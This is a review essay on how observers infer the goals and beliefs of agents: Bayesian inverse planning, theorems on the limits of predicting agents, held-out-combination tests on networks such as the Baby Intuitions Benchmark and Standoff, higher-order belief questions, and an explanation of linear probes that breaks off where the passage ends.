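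Another observer can assign probability only to the other three pairings, because no coffee drinker in its training ever believed a café was shut. After the same two choices, it gives a probability of 0.44 to "coffee, open", 0.44 to "tea, open" and 0.11 to "tea, shut". Under each of these explanations, one of the agent's two choices was a mistake. If the agent returns to the side street unchanged, this observer gives a probability of 0.46 that it will turn in. An agent that wants coffee and believes the café is shut would turn in with a probability of only 0.1.

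### The student and the food trucks

The psychologists Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe proposed in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009) that people understand one another in this way. Their early model assumed that the agent knows everything about its surroundings, so the model could infer goals but not mistaken beliefs. They then modelled goals and beliefs together in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011). Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues ran the most detailed test in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), comparing such a model with human judgements.

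In the main example, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, turns back and eats at the Korean truck. People who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. The Mexican truck never appears in the scene, so a rule that agents want whatever they move towards could not identify it as his goal.

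The café calculation kept the agent's belief fixed, but the student's belief changes when he looks around the corner. The full model therefore has a step for seeing and a step for learning. For a single action a, it is

P(b₀, b₁, g, o, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, g) · P(b₁ | o, b₀) · P(o | s) · P(b₀, g, s)

Here b₀ is the agent's belief before it looks, o is what it sees, b₁ is its belief afterwards and s is the true situation. From right to left, the factors are the observer's prior, the probability that the agent sees o from where it stands, the change in its belief and its choice of action. The planner gives each truck a value and subtracts a small amount for each step. The agent picks an action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected value), so it chooses at random when β = 0 and nearly always picks the best action when β is large. Baker and colleagues chose the β that best matched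 the participants' answers.

Sixteen people watched short animations of 73 such scenarios, each with a new agent. They rated how much the agent liked each truck and what it had at first believed about the far spot. The researchers compared the average ratings with the predictions of the full model and three simpler ones. One simpler model assumed that the agent's beliefs are always true, and another ignored the effort of walking. The third had no planner. It predicted the ratings from how the agent moved towards or away from each truck, using ten weights that the researchers fitted to the ratings.

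| Model | Correlation with ratings of desires | Correlation with ratings of beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| True beliefs only | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| No cost of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The model that could not attribute false beliefs to agents was also worse at inferring their desires. When an agent took a detour because of a false belief, the model had to attribute the detour to what the agent wanted.

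The motion cues are a behaviour rule, and they matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model did. Baker and colleagues fairly reply that the rule's predictions mostly fall into two clusters and miss the finer differences. Still, the belief ratings alone are weak evidence for a planner, so the case for one depends on a single model accounting for both belief and desire ratings. The 73 scenarios also fall into only seven basic types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. The high correlation for desires comes almost entirely from differences between these types. Within a type, the full model's predictions were barely related to the variation in people's desire ratings.

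A second experiment tested the same model on a new task. Participants knew which of three food carts an agent preferred, and had to infer from the agent's path where the carts stood and which were open. Across 19 paths, the full model's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the average ratings of 176 people, compared with 0.61 for motion cues. The researchers had to fit 48 new weights for the cues, but the full model needed no new principle. This is better evidence for a planner than the belief ratings are, because the same account of how agents see, learn and choose also worked for a different question.

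Both experiments measured how closely the model agreed with people, who could be wrong about an agent, and neither tested predictions of the agent's next move. Baker and colleagues also left five scenarios out of the first analysis because no rational agent would have behaved as the agent did in them. They built the planner and the separate variables for goals and beliefs into the model, so it meets the working definition of representing goals and beliefs. But its success cannot show that a network trained only to predict would develop anything similar.

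They do not claim that people consider every combination of belief and desire at once. Someone could first infer the student's desires from his whole route, then use them to work out what he had believed at the start. An exhaustive search would often be impossible because exact planning under uncertainty quickly requires too much computation, and the observer would have to plan for every hypothesis. Researchers therefore use approximate planners, and some now let a language model propose which goals and beliefs to consider.

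*The Theory of Mind Utility* (Gurney and Marsella, 2026) criticises this approach for its account of where beliefs come from. Models like Baker's create false beliefs by limiting what an agent can see, but people also form beliefs from what others tell them, and give more weight to those they trust. The source of a belief can greatly affect the inference. Suppose the observer had seen the café agent read a message from a reliable friend saying that the near café was shut, and so raised the probability that the agent believed this from 0.2 to 0.8. After the agent walks on, the probability that it wants coffee is then 0.45, instead of 0.22. Almost anyone would walk on after such a message, so doing so is weak evidence about the agent's goal.

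### One path, many possible minds

The café calculation assumed that the agent takes its best option 90% of the time. If the agent does so only 60% of the time, the probability of "coffee, shut" after the same two choices is 0.14 instead of 0.50, because either choice is now much more likely to be a mistake. The observer therefore has to know or infer how rational the agent is, as well as its goal and its belief.

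Even if an agent were perfectly rational, its behaviour would fit more than one goal. Inferring goals from behaviour in a known environment is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. These always include a reward of zero for everything, since every policy is then optimal. Doubling all rewards also leaves the best actions unchanged.

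More varied observations can reduce some of this ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied agents that choose somewhat at random but are more likely to pick the better action when its advantage is larger. They showed that an observer can resolve the ambiguity for such an agent by watching it in sufficiently different environments. The agent's errors are informative because it makes fewer of them when more is at stake.

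That solution depends on knowing how the agent turns its goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that without this knowledge, any behavior is compatible with any goal. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p that turns R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the agent's biases and mistakes. For any policy π, a planner that ignores its input and always produces π satisfies this equation for every reward function.

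At least three odd pairs fit any behaviour:

- An agent that wants nothing, with a planner that simply produces the observed policy.
- An agent that, in every situation, wants to perform exactly the action it performs, with a planner that grants this wish at once.
- An agent that wants to avoid exactly those actions, with a planner that always does what the agent wants least.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out these odd pairs. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the pair. Any pair that fits the behaviour also determines it, so a description of the pair must be at least roughly as long as a description of the behaviour. The odd pairs add almost nothing to that length, which puts them among the simplest. A realistic account of a person's wishes and biases is longer. The result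 depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the realistic account is very short, but they expect it to hold in any reasonable one.

Every realistic pair of a goal and a way of choosing also has a mirror image that is about as simple. In the café example, the mirror image of an agent that likes coffee and usually takes its best option is one that dislikes coffee just as much and usually takes its worst option. The two behave identically in every café, so an observer cannot tell them apart by watching longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people want or how they reason, and that it cannot derive these assumptions from behaviour. They think people share such assumptions, because people often agree about who is being irrational.

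How much this matters depends on what the observer is for. A system meant to help someone must not confuse liking coffee with hating it. For prediction, the mirror image is harmless, and an observer that used it would still count as having separate variables for goals and beliefs under the working definition. The agent that wants nothing is more of a problem, because its planner is effectively a behaviour rule and gives the observer no way to work out what the agent would do after hearing that a café has opened.

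### What an agent would do in new circumstances

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study a case that is easier for the observer in several ways. The observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve, and the agent always chooses what it expects to work best. The agent is also "grounded", which means that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the familiar environment. But the observer does not know the agent's underlying model of the world, and has to predict what the agent will do in an environment where nobody has seen it act.

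Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Patients fall into five equally common types, which neither the AI nor the observer can see. Blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1. In a new population, everyone also takes a second drug that sets their blood pressure to level 1. The table shows who recovers in the familiar population, then who would recover in the new one under each of two models the AI might have.

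| Patient type | Usual level | Familiar population | New population, first model | New population, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | 0 | B only | Neither | A only |
| 3 | 0 | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | B only | A only |
| Recover with A | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Recover with B | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit everything that happens in the familiar population. In the new population, an AI with the first model would choose B and an AI with the second would choose A. The observer cannot know which model the AI has, so the observer cannot predict the AI's choice.

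The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure is already at level 1. They can differ about the other 60% of patients, because the familiar population contains no evidence about how those patients would respond at level 1. The observer can still calculate limits. Treatment B works for at least the 40% of patients it is known to help at level 1, and at most for everyone. Treatment A works for at least 20% and at most 80%. B's advantage over A in the AI's own estimate is therefore between 40 − 80 = −40 and 100 − 20 = 80 percentage points, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

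Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it isn't the best under any model compatible with the agent's past behaviour. They call the agent strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. With only two treatments to choose from, the two definitions are equivalent.

Their first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision after a change that sets some variable to a known value, such as the blood pressure drug. The observer compares the lowest success rate that one decision could have, across all compatible models, with the highest that another could have. If the first decision's lowest rate is above the second's highest, the agent will not choose the second. If no pair of decisions passes this test, every decision is best in some compatible models and not in others,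 so no analysis of the same behaviour can determine which one the agent will choose.

An agent is easier to predict if the new condition was already common. Suppose 80% of the familiar patients had been at level 1, where B helped all of them and A helped half. B would then work for at least 80% of the new population, and A for at most 40% + 20% = 60%, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose B. The prediction is safe because most of the new population resembles patients the AI has already treated, which makes it interpolation in a precise sense.

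Observing the agent in several environments narrows the limits further. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not how, an observer can rule out nothing from its past behaviour. Weaker assumptions also widen the limits. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the AI's beliefs about the familiar population to be slightly wrong, B's lowest possible advantage in the example fell from −40 to −55 percentage points.

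These limits apply to an observer with no prior assumptions about which models are more plausible. Inverse planning starts with such assumptions, like the probability of 0.8 that the agent believes the café is open, so it can make a best guess where the theorem rules out certainty. If an observer regularly predicts agents correctly when their past behaviour is consistent with several decisions, its success must come partly from what it assumed about them beforehand.

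### What competent agents must have learned

Other theorems work in the opposite direction, from what an agent can do to what it must have learned about its world. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that has to make good decisions after its environment changes, without further training. Each change is an intervention that alters one variable and leaves the mechanisms of the others intact. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent whose decisions remain close to optimal across a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model, which describes which variables affect which others and how strongly. The model becomes exact as the decisions become optimal.

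The proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose one intervention makes decision A better by an amount x, and another makes decision B better by an amount y. A researcher tells the agent that the first will happen with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. As q increases, an optimal agent switches from B to A when q · x = (1 − q) · y, so the researcher can calculate the ratio of x to y from the value of q at the switch. By repeating this for many mixtures of interventions, the researcher can recover the causal relations, even between variables that the agent never observes.

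Richens and Everitt illustrate the result with a doctor who moves to a ward where all patients have received some treatment. The doctor must judge straight away, without experimenting, which patients are at risk. To do this well for a wide range of treatments, the doctor must know how each treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result in *General agents contain world models* for agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. Their method derives a model of the world from an agent's policy and goals. They compare this with planning, which derives a policy from a goal and a model, and inverse planning, which derives a goal from a policy and a model.

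Before the agent tries an action 100 times, a researcher can ask it to choose between two goals, getting a certain result at most k times or getting it more than k times. A competent agent chooses "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. If it switches at about k = 30, the action must have that result with a probability near 0.3. The researcher can infer this probability from the agent's choices even though nobody trained the agent to report it.

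For goals that consist of up to n steps in sequence, and an agent that succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, the error in a probability P recovered in this way is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P = 0.3 and n = 101, an agent that succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent must have learned P to within about 0.09. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that only pursues immediate results (n = 1) need not contain any information about these probabilities.

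The theorem assumes that the agent sees everything relevant in its environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the approach to agents that see only part of their environment and perform well only on average. These agents bet on what they will observe after a series of actions. If two histories call for opposite bets, each with a clear margin, an agent whose memory is in the same state after both must bet the same way, and so loses more often than necessary after at least one of them. An agent with low average losses therefore cannot have a memory that merges many such histories. But it need not remember distinctions on which it never has to bet.

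### Does the same hold for observers?

We need further conditions to infer from the results of Nayebi and of Richens and colleagues that an observer must have learned a model of other agents' minds if it predicts enough different agents. Their theorems are not about observers of other agents, and neither Nayebi nor Richens and colleagues draw this conclusion.

If we applied Richens and Everitt's theorem to an observer, its decision would be its prediction and its reward would be accuracy. The theorem fits this case quite well because it covers tasks in which a decision does not affect the environment, and Richens and Everitt mention prediction as an example. It suits ToMnet, which only watches, but not an observer that also plays, as in the kitchen game of Sequeira and colleagues.

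The tests would also have to vary the agent's goal and belief separately, over a wide range, and the observer would have to stay accurate throughout. ToMnet's swap tests did not do this. The changes must affect what the agent does. An observer can predict where a tea drinker will go without inferring whether the drinker believes the near café is open or shut, because the drinker walks to the far one either way.

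Under these conditions, Nayebi's argument about memory applies directly. Suppose an observer has seen two coffee drinkers, and the evidence shows that one believes the near café is open and the other believes it is shut. The first walks past it with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.9. If the observer's memory is in the same state for both drinkers, the observer has to make the same bet about each and will be right half the time on average. An observer whose memory is in a different state for each can be right 90% of the time. An observer would therefore need a memory that distinguishes the two beliefs to do well on many bets of this kind.

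But a memory can distinguish beliefs without having a variable for them. With four goals and ten beliefs, an observer might have one memory state for each of the 40 pairs and a separate link from each state to an action. This observer would satisfy the theorem as well as one with separate variables for goal and belief. Nayebi proves that two agents with low losses and no unnecessary memory must have the same memory states, apart from how the states are labelled. Numbering the 40 pairs from 1 to 40 only relabels them, so the two observers count as the same under the theorem, although only the one with separate variables meets the working definition.

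Richens and colleagues also point out that their theorem proves that a policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses that model, for example to plan. The working definition requires the agent to use the model too.

These theorems hold regardless of how an agent was trained, so they don't depend on whether some pairs of goal and belief were missing from the two observers' training, which is the only fact that could distinguish the observers.

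## What happens when combinations of goal and belief are held out of training?

An observer might represent goals and beliefs separately and combine them, or it might store an entry for each pairing of a goal with a belief. Researchers can distinguish these two kinds of observer by leaving some pairings out of training, provided that every goal and every belief still appears in other pairings during training.

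### Twelve cells for training, four for testing

In a hypothetical maze, corridors lead north, east, south and west, each to a differently coloured object. A longer outer path leads to all four objects, which change places from maze to maze. On its way in, the agent reads a false notice that one of the corridors is blocked, and believes it. The agent takes the corridor to the object of its favourite colour unless it believes that corridor is blocked, in which case it takes the outer path. Four possible favourite colours and four possible beliefs make 16 kinds of agent, and the observer trains on 12 of them.

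| Favourite colour | Believes north is blocked | Believes east is blocked | Believes south is blocked | Believes west is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Test | Train | Train | Train |
| Orange | Train | Test | Train | Train |
| Green | Train | Train | Test | Train |
| Pink | Train | Train | Train | Test |

Each goal and each belief occurs in three training cells, so an unfamiliar goal or belief cannot explain a failure in a test cell.

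In a maze with blue at the north end, orange at the east, green at the south and pink at the west, all 12 kinds of training agent walk straight to their object, because the notice names a corridor other than theirs. Only the four test kinds take the outer path. An observer that averages over a list of known types has none that does this. If agents take a wrong route one time in ten, this observer gives the outer path a probability of at most 0.1, however much it has seen of the agent. An observer with a goal variable, a belief variable and a planner can predict that an orange-seeker who thinks the east corridor is blocked will take the outer path.

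In many other mazes, the list does just as well as the planner, because the held-out pairing does not affect the route.

An observer would also fail in the first maze if it learned how much each goal and each belief raises the chance of a detour there and added the two amounts. No training agent made a detour in that maze, so all the amounts would be zero and the sum would predict no detour for the test agents either. To succeed, the observer has to check whether the corridor the agent believes is blocked is the one that leads to its goal.

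However, a system can pass this check by combining two behaviour rules. The first is that an agent goes to the colour it went to before, and the second is that an agent does not enter a corridor named on a notice it has read. Together they predict the outer path, although neither refers to a goal or a belief. Success on the held-out combinations therefore shows that the system is not relying on a list of pairings, but it could still be combining behaviour rules.

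An observer that follows these two rules stores a colour and a corridor separately and uses both, so it meets much of the working definition. But the stored corridor tracks notices rather than beliefs, so the observer would mispredict an agent that had heard about the blockage from a friend, or one that could not read. A stricter test would therefore add an unfamiliar cue to the unfamiliar pairing, as the goggles test does for chimpanzees.

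The number of missing cells also matters. If the observer trained only on the four diagonal cells, it would see every goal and every belief, but each goal would always be paired with the same belief. It couldn't tell from the data whether an agent's detours depended on its favourite colour or on its notice, so even a good learner might fail on the other 12 cells.

### Twenty-four places, some believed closed

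Doering and colleagues tested whether their network, which keeps preferences and beliefs in separate variables, could handle patterns of belief absent from its training. They simulated agents walking among 24 places, four for each of six activities, such as eating, studying and exercising. Each agent picks an activity, chooses a place for it from those it believes are open, and walks there by a nearly shortest route. All 24 places are open, so any belief that a place is closed is false.

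The network trained on 2,040 walks by 15 agents with different preferences. Each agent appeared with each of eight belief configurations. In one, the agent had no false beliefs, and in the others it believed that three to five places were closed. For testing, the researchers held out two more configurations with five closed places each and created 15 new agents with independently drawn preferences.

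This differs from the four-by-four design, because training covered every pairing of a training agent with a training configuration, and the held-out configurations themselves are new. In one, training agents had believed each of the five places closed, but never all five at once. The other includes two places that no training agent ever believed closed. The published scores pool the two configurations, so they do not show whether the network performed better on recombined beliefs than on new ones.

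For each prediction, the network receives ten past walks by an agent, five of its recent walks and the beginning of its current one. The network estimates how much the agent likes each place from the past walks. It estimates which places the agent believes are open by comparing the past walks with the recent ones. For example, an agent that has stopped visiting a café may think the café has closed. The part of the network that predicts the destination receives only these two sets of estimates and a summary of the current walk. Doering and colleagues call this restriction a bottleneck. During training, the network also receives the agents' true preferences and beliefs as labels.

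A control network had the same inputs and labels but no bottleneck, so it could predict the destination from anything in its summaries of the past walks. Another network received only the current walk. The table shows how often each network's top prediction was right for new agents, after half the walk and after all of it.

| Network | Familiar beliefs, half of walk | Familiar beliefs, full walk | Held-out beliefs, half of walk | Held-out beliefs, full walk |
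|---|---|---|---|---|
| With bottleneck | 36.1% | 56.9% | 38.0% | 55.9% |
| Without bottleneck | 27.5% | 42.8% | 28.8% | 44.9% |
| Current walk only | 26.5% | 45.7% | 27.5% | 43.8% |

Guessing at random would be right about 4% of the time. With held-out beliefs, the bottleneck network beat the control by 9 percentage points at the halfway mark and by 11 at the end. Its lead was about as large when the beliefs were familiar, so the result doesn't show that separate variables help with unfamiliar beliefs in particular. The network that saw only the current walk had very little information about what the agent believed, and holding out beliefs made almost no difference to its accuracy. The held-out configurations were evidently not much harder to predict than the familiar ones.

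The best predictor in the study had no belief variable. It used a simple form of inverse planning to infer only the agent's destination, based on how often the agent had gone to each place before and how directly it was walking there now. For new agents with held-out beliefs, it was right 39.8% of the time halfway through the walk and 94.2% at the end. It had the advantage of a built-in assumption that agents take nearly shortest routes, which the networks had to learn.

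The bottleneck network's lead was also unstable. When the researchers compared the two networks again over five training runs instead of three, the control was right 25.3% of the time on known agents with familiar beliefs, while the bottleneck network was right 19.6% of the time. So Doering and colleagues do not claim that the bottleneck makes predictions more accurate. They value it because it gives researchers a belief and a preference they can edit.

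### A belief variable that hardly matters

When beliefs were familiar, the bottleneck network predicted new agents about as well as known ones. After half of the walk, it was right 36.1% of the time for new agents and 36.3% for known ones. After the full walk, it was right 56.9% and 55.6% of the time, respectively. Judged by its success with new agents, the network generalised almost perfectly.

Its estimates of what agents believed were much worse. Doering and colleagues measured them with an F1 score, which is high only if the network finds most of the places the agent believes are closed and marks few others as closed. The network scored 33%. The researchers point out that a network that marked every place as open would score zero. But one that marked every place as closed would score 24%, because agents believed about 13.5% of places were closed. The network classified 76% of all places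 correctly, while marking every place as open would have been correct for 86%. Its accuracy was low partly because training penalised a missed closure five times as heavily as a false alarm, which encourages the network to mark too many places as closed.

The researchers then trained a version of the network without the belief variable. When agents held familiar beliefs, its accuracy at predicting destinations stayed within one percentage point of the full network's, for known and new agents alike, and was slightly higher at some stages of the walk. Removing the preference variable instead made the predictions substantially worse. Doering and colleagues reply that the belief variable is meant to answer questions about what an agent would do if it believed something else, which a network without one cannot do. That is fair, but it means that predictive accuracy is almost no evidence of how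 well the belief variable works.

Editing the variables is a more direct test. Halfway through an agent's walk, the researchers replaced its estimated preferences with those typical of another activity and left everything else unchanged. For new agents, this raised the predicted probability of going somewhere for that activity by an average of 13.5 percentage points. Substituting a preference for that activity alone raised it by about 33 points. The predictions depend on the preference variable and shift in the expected direction when it is edited.

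To edit beliefs, the researchers chose walks to one of an agent's three favourite places, then marked that destination as closed and the other places for the same activity as open. The probability of the original destination fell by only 2.4 points for new agents and 1.5 points for known ones. It should have fallen to zero, because no agent in the simulation ever walks to a place it believes is closed. The drop was statistically reliable for new agents, but for known agents it became borderline once the researchers allowed for many of the walks coming from the same agent.

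They also gave the simulated agents the same edited preferences or beliefs and checked where they went. The network's top prediction matched the agent's new destination in only 8% to 10% of cases, though the destination was among its top five in about a third. On average, marking a place as closed in this test did not reduce the predicted probability that the agent would go there.

Doering and colleagues attribute the weak belief results mainly to how rare false beliefs were in training. When they added configurations with up to 12 closed places, the F1 score rose to about 52% for known and new agents. But closures were also much more common in this setup, at about 30% of places, and marking everything as closed would have scored 46%. The higher score is therefore weak evidence that the network had become better at identifying beliefs. Better evidence is that setting all beliefs to "open"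 changed its predictions about twice as much as before, which shows that they depended more on the belief variable.

This network would thus have predicted new agents with almost the same accuracy with or without its belief variable. Holding out belief configurations did not solve the problem, because beliefs affected the destination on too few walks. An agent that liked all 24 places equally and had no false beliefs would choose one of the places closed in a typical training configuration on only about one walk in seven. A more informative score would count only walks on which the agent would have gone somewhere else if it had believed that every place was open.

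### Preferences in unfamiliar mazes

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues held out combinations of a different kind in the *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, released in 2021 with tasks adapted from experiments on infants. In each task, the observer watches eight short videos of a simple shape moving about a grid, then sees two possible endings, one expected and one unexpected. The observer passes if the unexpected ending surprises it more, which for a network means a larger error in predicting the next step. Chance performance is 50%.

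In the preference task, the shape goes to the same one of two objects in all eight videos, and that object stands in roughly the same place each time. The objects then swap places. If the observer thinks the shape wants the object, it should be surprised when the shape goes to the old place. If it has only learned where the shape goes, it should be surprised when the shape goes to the same object in its new place.

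Training included the parts of the preference task separately, but never together. In 10,000 episodes, an agent crossed the grid to a single object. In another 10,000, it chose consistently between two objects that were both right beside it. To pass the task, an observer has to combine what it learned about navigation and preferences. Smaller sets of episodes showed one agent replacing another, and an agent fetching a key to free itself from an enclosure. Because the agents see the whole grid, the benchmark tests goals but not false beliefs. Gandhi and colleagues suggest a test of beliefs as the next step.

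Three networks that, like ToMnet, summarise an agent's past episodes in an embedding learned the training tasks well but scored 26%, 48% and 48% on the preference task. The two that scored near chance mostly predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object. The one that scored 26% had learned to predict that the agent would return to the same place, so it was usually wrong after the swap. All three scored at least 93% at predicting that an agent would stop making a detour once the obstacle had gone. But two of them scored close to chance when they had to take into account whether the agent had moved efficiently in the past.

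These failures suggest that the networks did not combine the two skills, but there are other possible explanations. Gandhi and colleagues point out that the episodes in the preference task are longer than the training episodes about preferences, so the part of the network that summarises past behaviour may have handled their length poorly. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) report in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* that one of the networks had also learned the preference training task much less well than another.

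Stojnić and colleagues showed the same kinds of videos to 11-month-old infants over video calls, with 47 to 49 infants for each of six tasks in the main experiment. They used looking time to measure surprise. The infants looked longer at the unexpected ending in two tasks, the preference task and the one in which an agent keeps making a needless detour. They did not reliably look longer at it in the other four, which involved a new agent, an unreachable object, an agent that had always moved inefficiently and a key that was no longer needed. The researchers suggest that changes in the layout or the unfamiliar key may have confused the infants.

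The infants passed the preference task, which all three networks failed, and they did so without thousands of training episodes in these grids. But the infants did not pass every task, so a high score on the benchmark does not measure how infant-like an observer is.

Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) used inverse planning to reach nearly perfect scores on the benchmark in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*. Their observer has one variable for an agent's preferences among objects and another for how efficiently it moves, and it updates both after each episode. With a uniform prior over two objects, for example, eight trips to the blue one would give a probability of 0.9 that the agent goes to blue next. If the agent then heads for red, the probabilities of the two goals change sharply, and the observer measures surprise by the size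 of this change. The observer excludes out-of-reach objects from the possible goals, on the assumption that the agent knows they are unreachable.

This observer scored 99.7% on the preference task and between 95% and 99.7% on all the others. It can apply a preference in a new layout because its planner can compute a route in any layout. However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote the planner and the rules of the grid by hand, and their observer received the positions of the agent and the objects directly, whereas the networks worked from video. Its success shows that separate variables and a planner are sufficient for these tasks, but not that training on the 28,000 episodes could produce them. A later transformer that learned to predict the next video frame did better than the early networks on the same tasks, though its predictions were weaker on new tasks involving beliefs and interactions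 between agents.

### Nine states of knowledge

*Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues) turns the chimpanzees' contest for food into a benchmark for networks. Two treats of different sizes go into two of five boxes, and may then move to other boxes. An opponent watches, but its view is sometimes blocked. The opponent is closer to the boxes, so it gets whichever box it chooses, and it always heads for the best treat it knows about. The network sees everything and has to pick the box with the best treat that the opponent will leave.

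The opponent may know where the larger treat is, be wrong about it or be unaware of it, and the same is true for the smaller treat, which gives nine possible combinations of beliefs. The opponent's goal never changes, so these combinations pair two beliefs rather than a goal and a belief. There are 47,040 different trials, including those without an opponent.

Michelson and colleagues used a small network with a memory and no special parts for representing beliefs. When they trained it on all nine states, it chose correctly in at least 97% of trials. When they trained it on only one state, it did just as well on that state, but it usually did well on others only if the best choice was the same. To approximate a chimpanzee's experience in such experiments, they also trained the network on every kind of trial without an opponent, plus trials with an opponent that knew where both treats were.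 It did not generalise well to opponents that were wrong or unaware.

Another training set contained only the three matching states, in which the opponent knew about both treats, was wrong about both or was unaware of both. The other six states were held out. The network did nearly perfectly on some of these and badly on others, again depending mostly on whether the same size of treat was the right choice. But the opponent's knowledge of the two treats always matched in training, so the network had little chance to learn which treat mattered. Its failures on the mixed states are therefore weaker evidence against it than failures after training on, say, six of the nine states would be.

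One mixed state, in which the opponent is unaware of the larger treat and wrong about where the smaller one is, was hard for every network that had not trained on it. The opponent goes to the box where it thinks the smaller treat is, and in 34.5% of these trials that box contains the larger treat. A rule such as "take the larger treat unless the opponent saw where it is" fails in these cases. The correct choice depends on which box the opponent believes holds the smaller treat, as well as on whether the opponent is mistaken.

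Michelson and colleagues conclude that their network tends to learn shallow patterns instead of making inferences about the opponent. However, some of the same failures occurred in trials without an opponent, where the larger treat is always the right choice and there are no beliefs to track. Most networks trained on one set of these trials did badly on the others, which differ only in the sequence of events. These networks had trouble following treats through unfamiliar sequences, and that alone could explain some of the errors with an opponent. Only errors beyond those the network makes without an opponent can count as evidence about how it handles beliefs.

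### Beliefs about beliefs

Wang and Wang (2025), in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, trained small language models from scratch on stories in which characters enter a room, move an object to one of several containers and leave. Every training question was first-order, such as where Oliver thinks the object is. The held-out test questions used familiar words but nested one belief inside another, which the models had never seen. These questions were second-order, such as where Oliver thinks Jack thinks the object is, or third-order, with one more character.

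The models answered nearly all first-order questions correctly. In the simplest stories, with four characters and three containers, they answered 78.7% of second-order questions correctly and 69.3% of third-order ones. Guessing among the containers would give 33.3%. Wang and Wang conclude that the models generalised spontaneously to higher orders, without needing more advanced skills.

Guessing among the containers is too low a standard, though, because the correct answer to a second-order question in these stories is always the answer to one of two first-order questions, which the models had already learned to answer. When the question is where Oliver thinks Jack believes the object is, the answer is Jack's own belief if Oliver was in the room when Jack left, since Oliver then knows where Jack thinks the object is. Otherwise, the answer defaults to Oliver's own belief.

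Suppose a model ignores Jack altogether and reports where Oliver thinks the object is. With n characters, let m be the number of cases in which one character is present when another leaves. A randomly chosen ordered pair of characters is such a case with probability e = m / (n(n − 1)). The model is right in all the other cases, and also when the two characters happen to have the same one of q containers in mind:

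P(correct) = 1 − e + e/q

With n = 4, m = 4 and q = 3, e is 1/3 and the model would be right 77.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as the trained models were. The table shows the same comparison for all the stories with three containers.

| Characters (n) | Departures witnessed (m) | Trained models | Always giving the first character's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 78.7% | 77.8% |
| 5 | 7 | 70.0% | 76.7% |
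| 5 | 8 | 62% | 73.3% |
| 6 | 7 | 65.9% | 84.4% |
| 6 | 8 | 61.9% | 82.2% |
| 6 | 9 | 55.8% | 80.0% |

In all but the simplest stories, the trained models did worse than this shortcut. They did better than they would have by always reporting Jack's belief, which would score between 49% and 60%. A model could therefore get scores like these by sometimes picking one of the two named characters and sometimes the other, without considering who saw whom leave. Larger models did better, and those with about a billion parameters scored above 80%, but the shortcut would score between 70% and 84% across all the stories, depending on the numbers of characters and containers.

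These results don't prove that the models used a shortcut, because they may have sometimes worked out what Oliver knew about Jack and made mistakes at other times. Overall accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations, but answers to questions where Oliver and Jack have different containers in mind can help. On these questions, a model that follows who saw whom should give Jack's answer more often when Oliver watched Jack leave than when he didn't, whereas a model that ignores this will be equally likely to give Jack's answer in both cases.

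## Can a network represent others' intentions and still fail with new partners?

Here the observer is a network that learns to play a game with the agents it watches. Training rewards it for playing well, not for predicting its partners. If it still keeps information about where they are heading or what they can do, that information either helps it play or is a by-product of how it processes its input. Researchers can look for this information inside the network and separately measure how well the network plays with partners it has never met. Some networks contain the information but still play poorly with new partners.

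### How a probe works

As a player chooses an action, each layer of its network computes a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property of the partner from these numbers. With 128 activations *h* and three places where the partner might go, a linear probe computes

p = softmax(W · *h* + b)

Here W holds 3 × 128 weights, b holds three more numbers, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add to 1. Researchers record many games, fit W and b on some of them, and measure the probe's accuracy on the others. The player's weights stay fixed. Linear probes are popular because a more powerful probe could compute the answer itself from what the player sees.

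A probe's accuracy can be misleading. If a partner goes to the same place in 99% of games, a probe can be right 99% of the time without using the activations. The probe may also detect something correlated with the partner's destination, such as the partner's distance from each place. And the information may not come from training, since Mikulik and colleagues found that even untrained networks had internal states fairly similar to the optimal ones.

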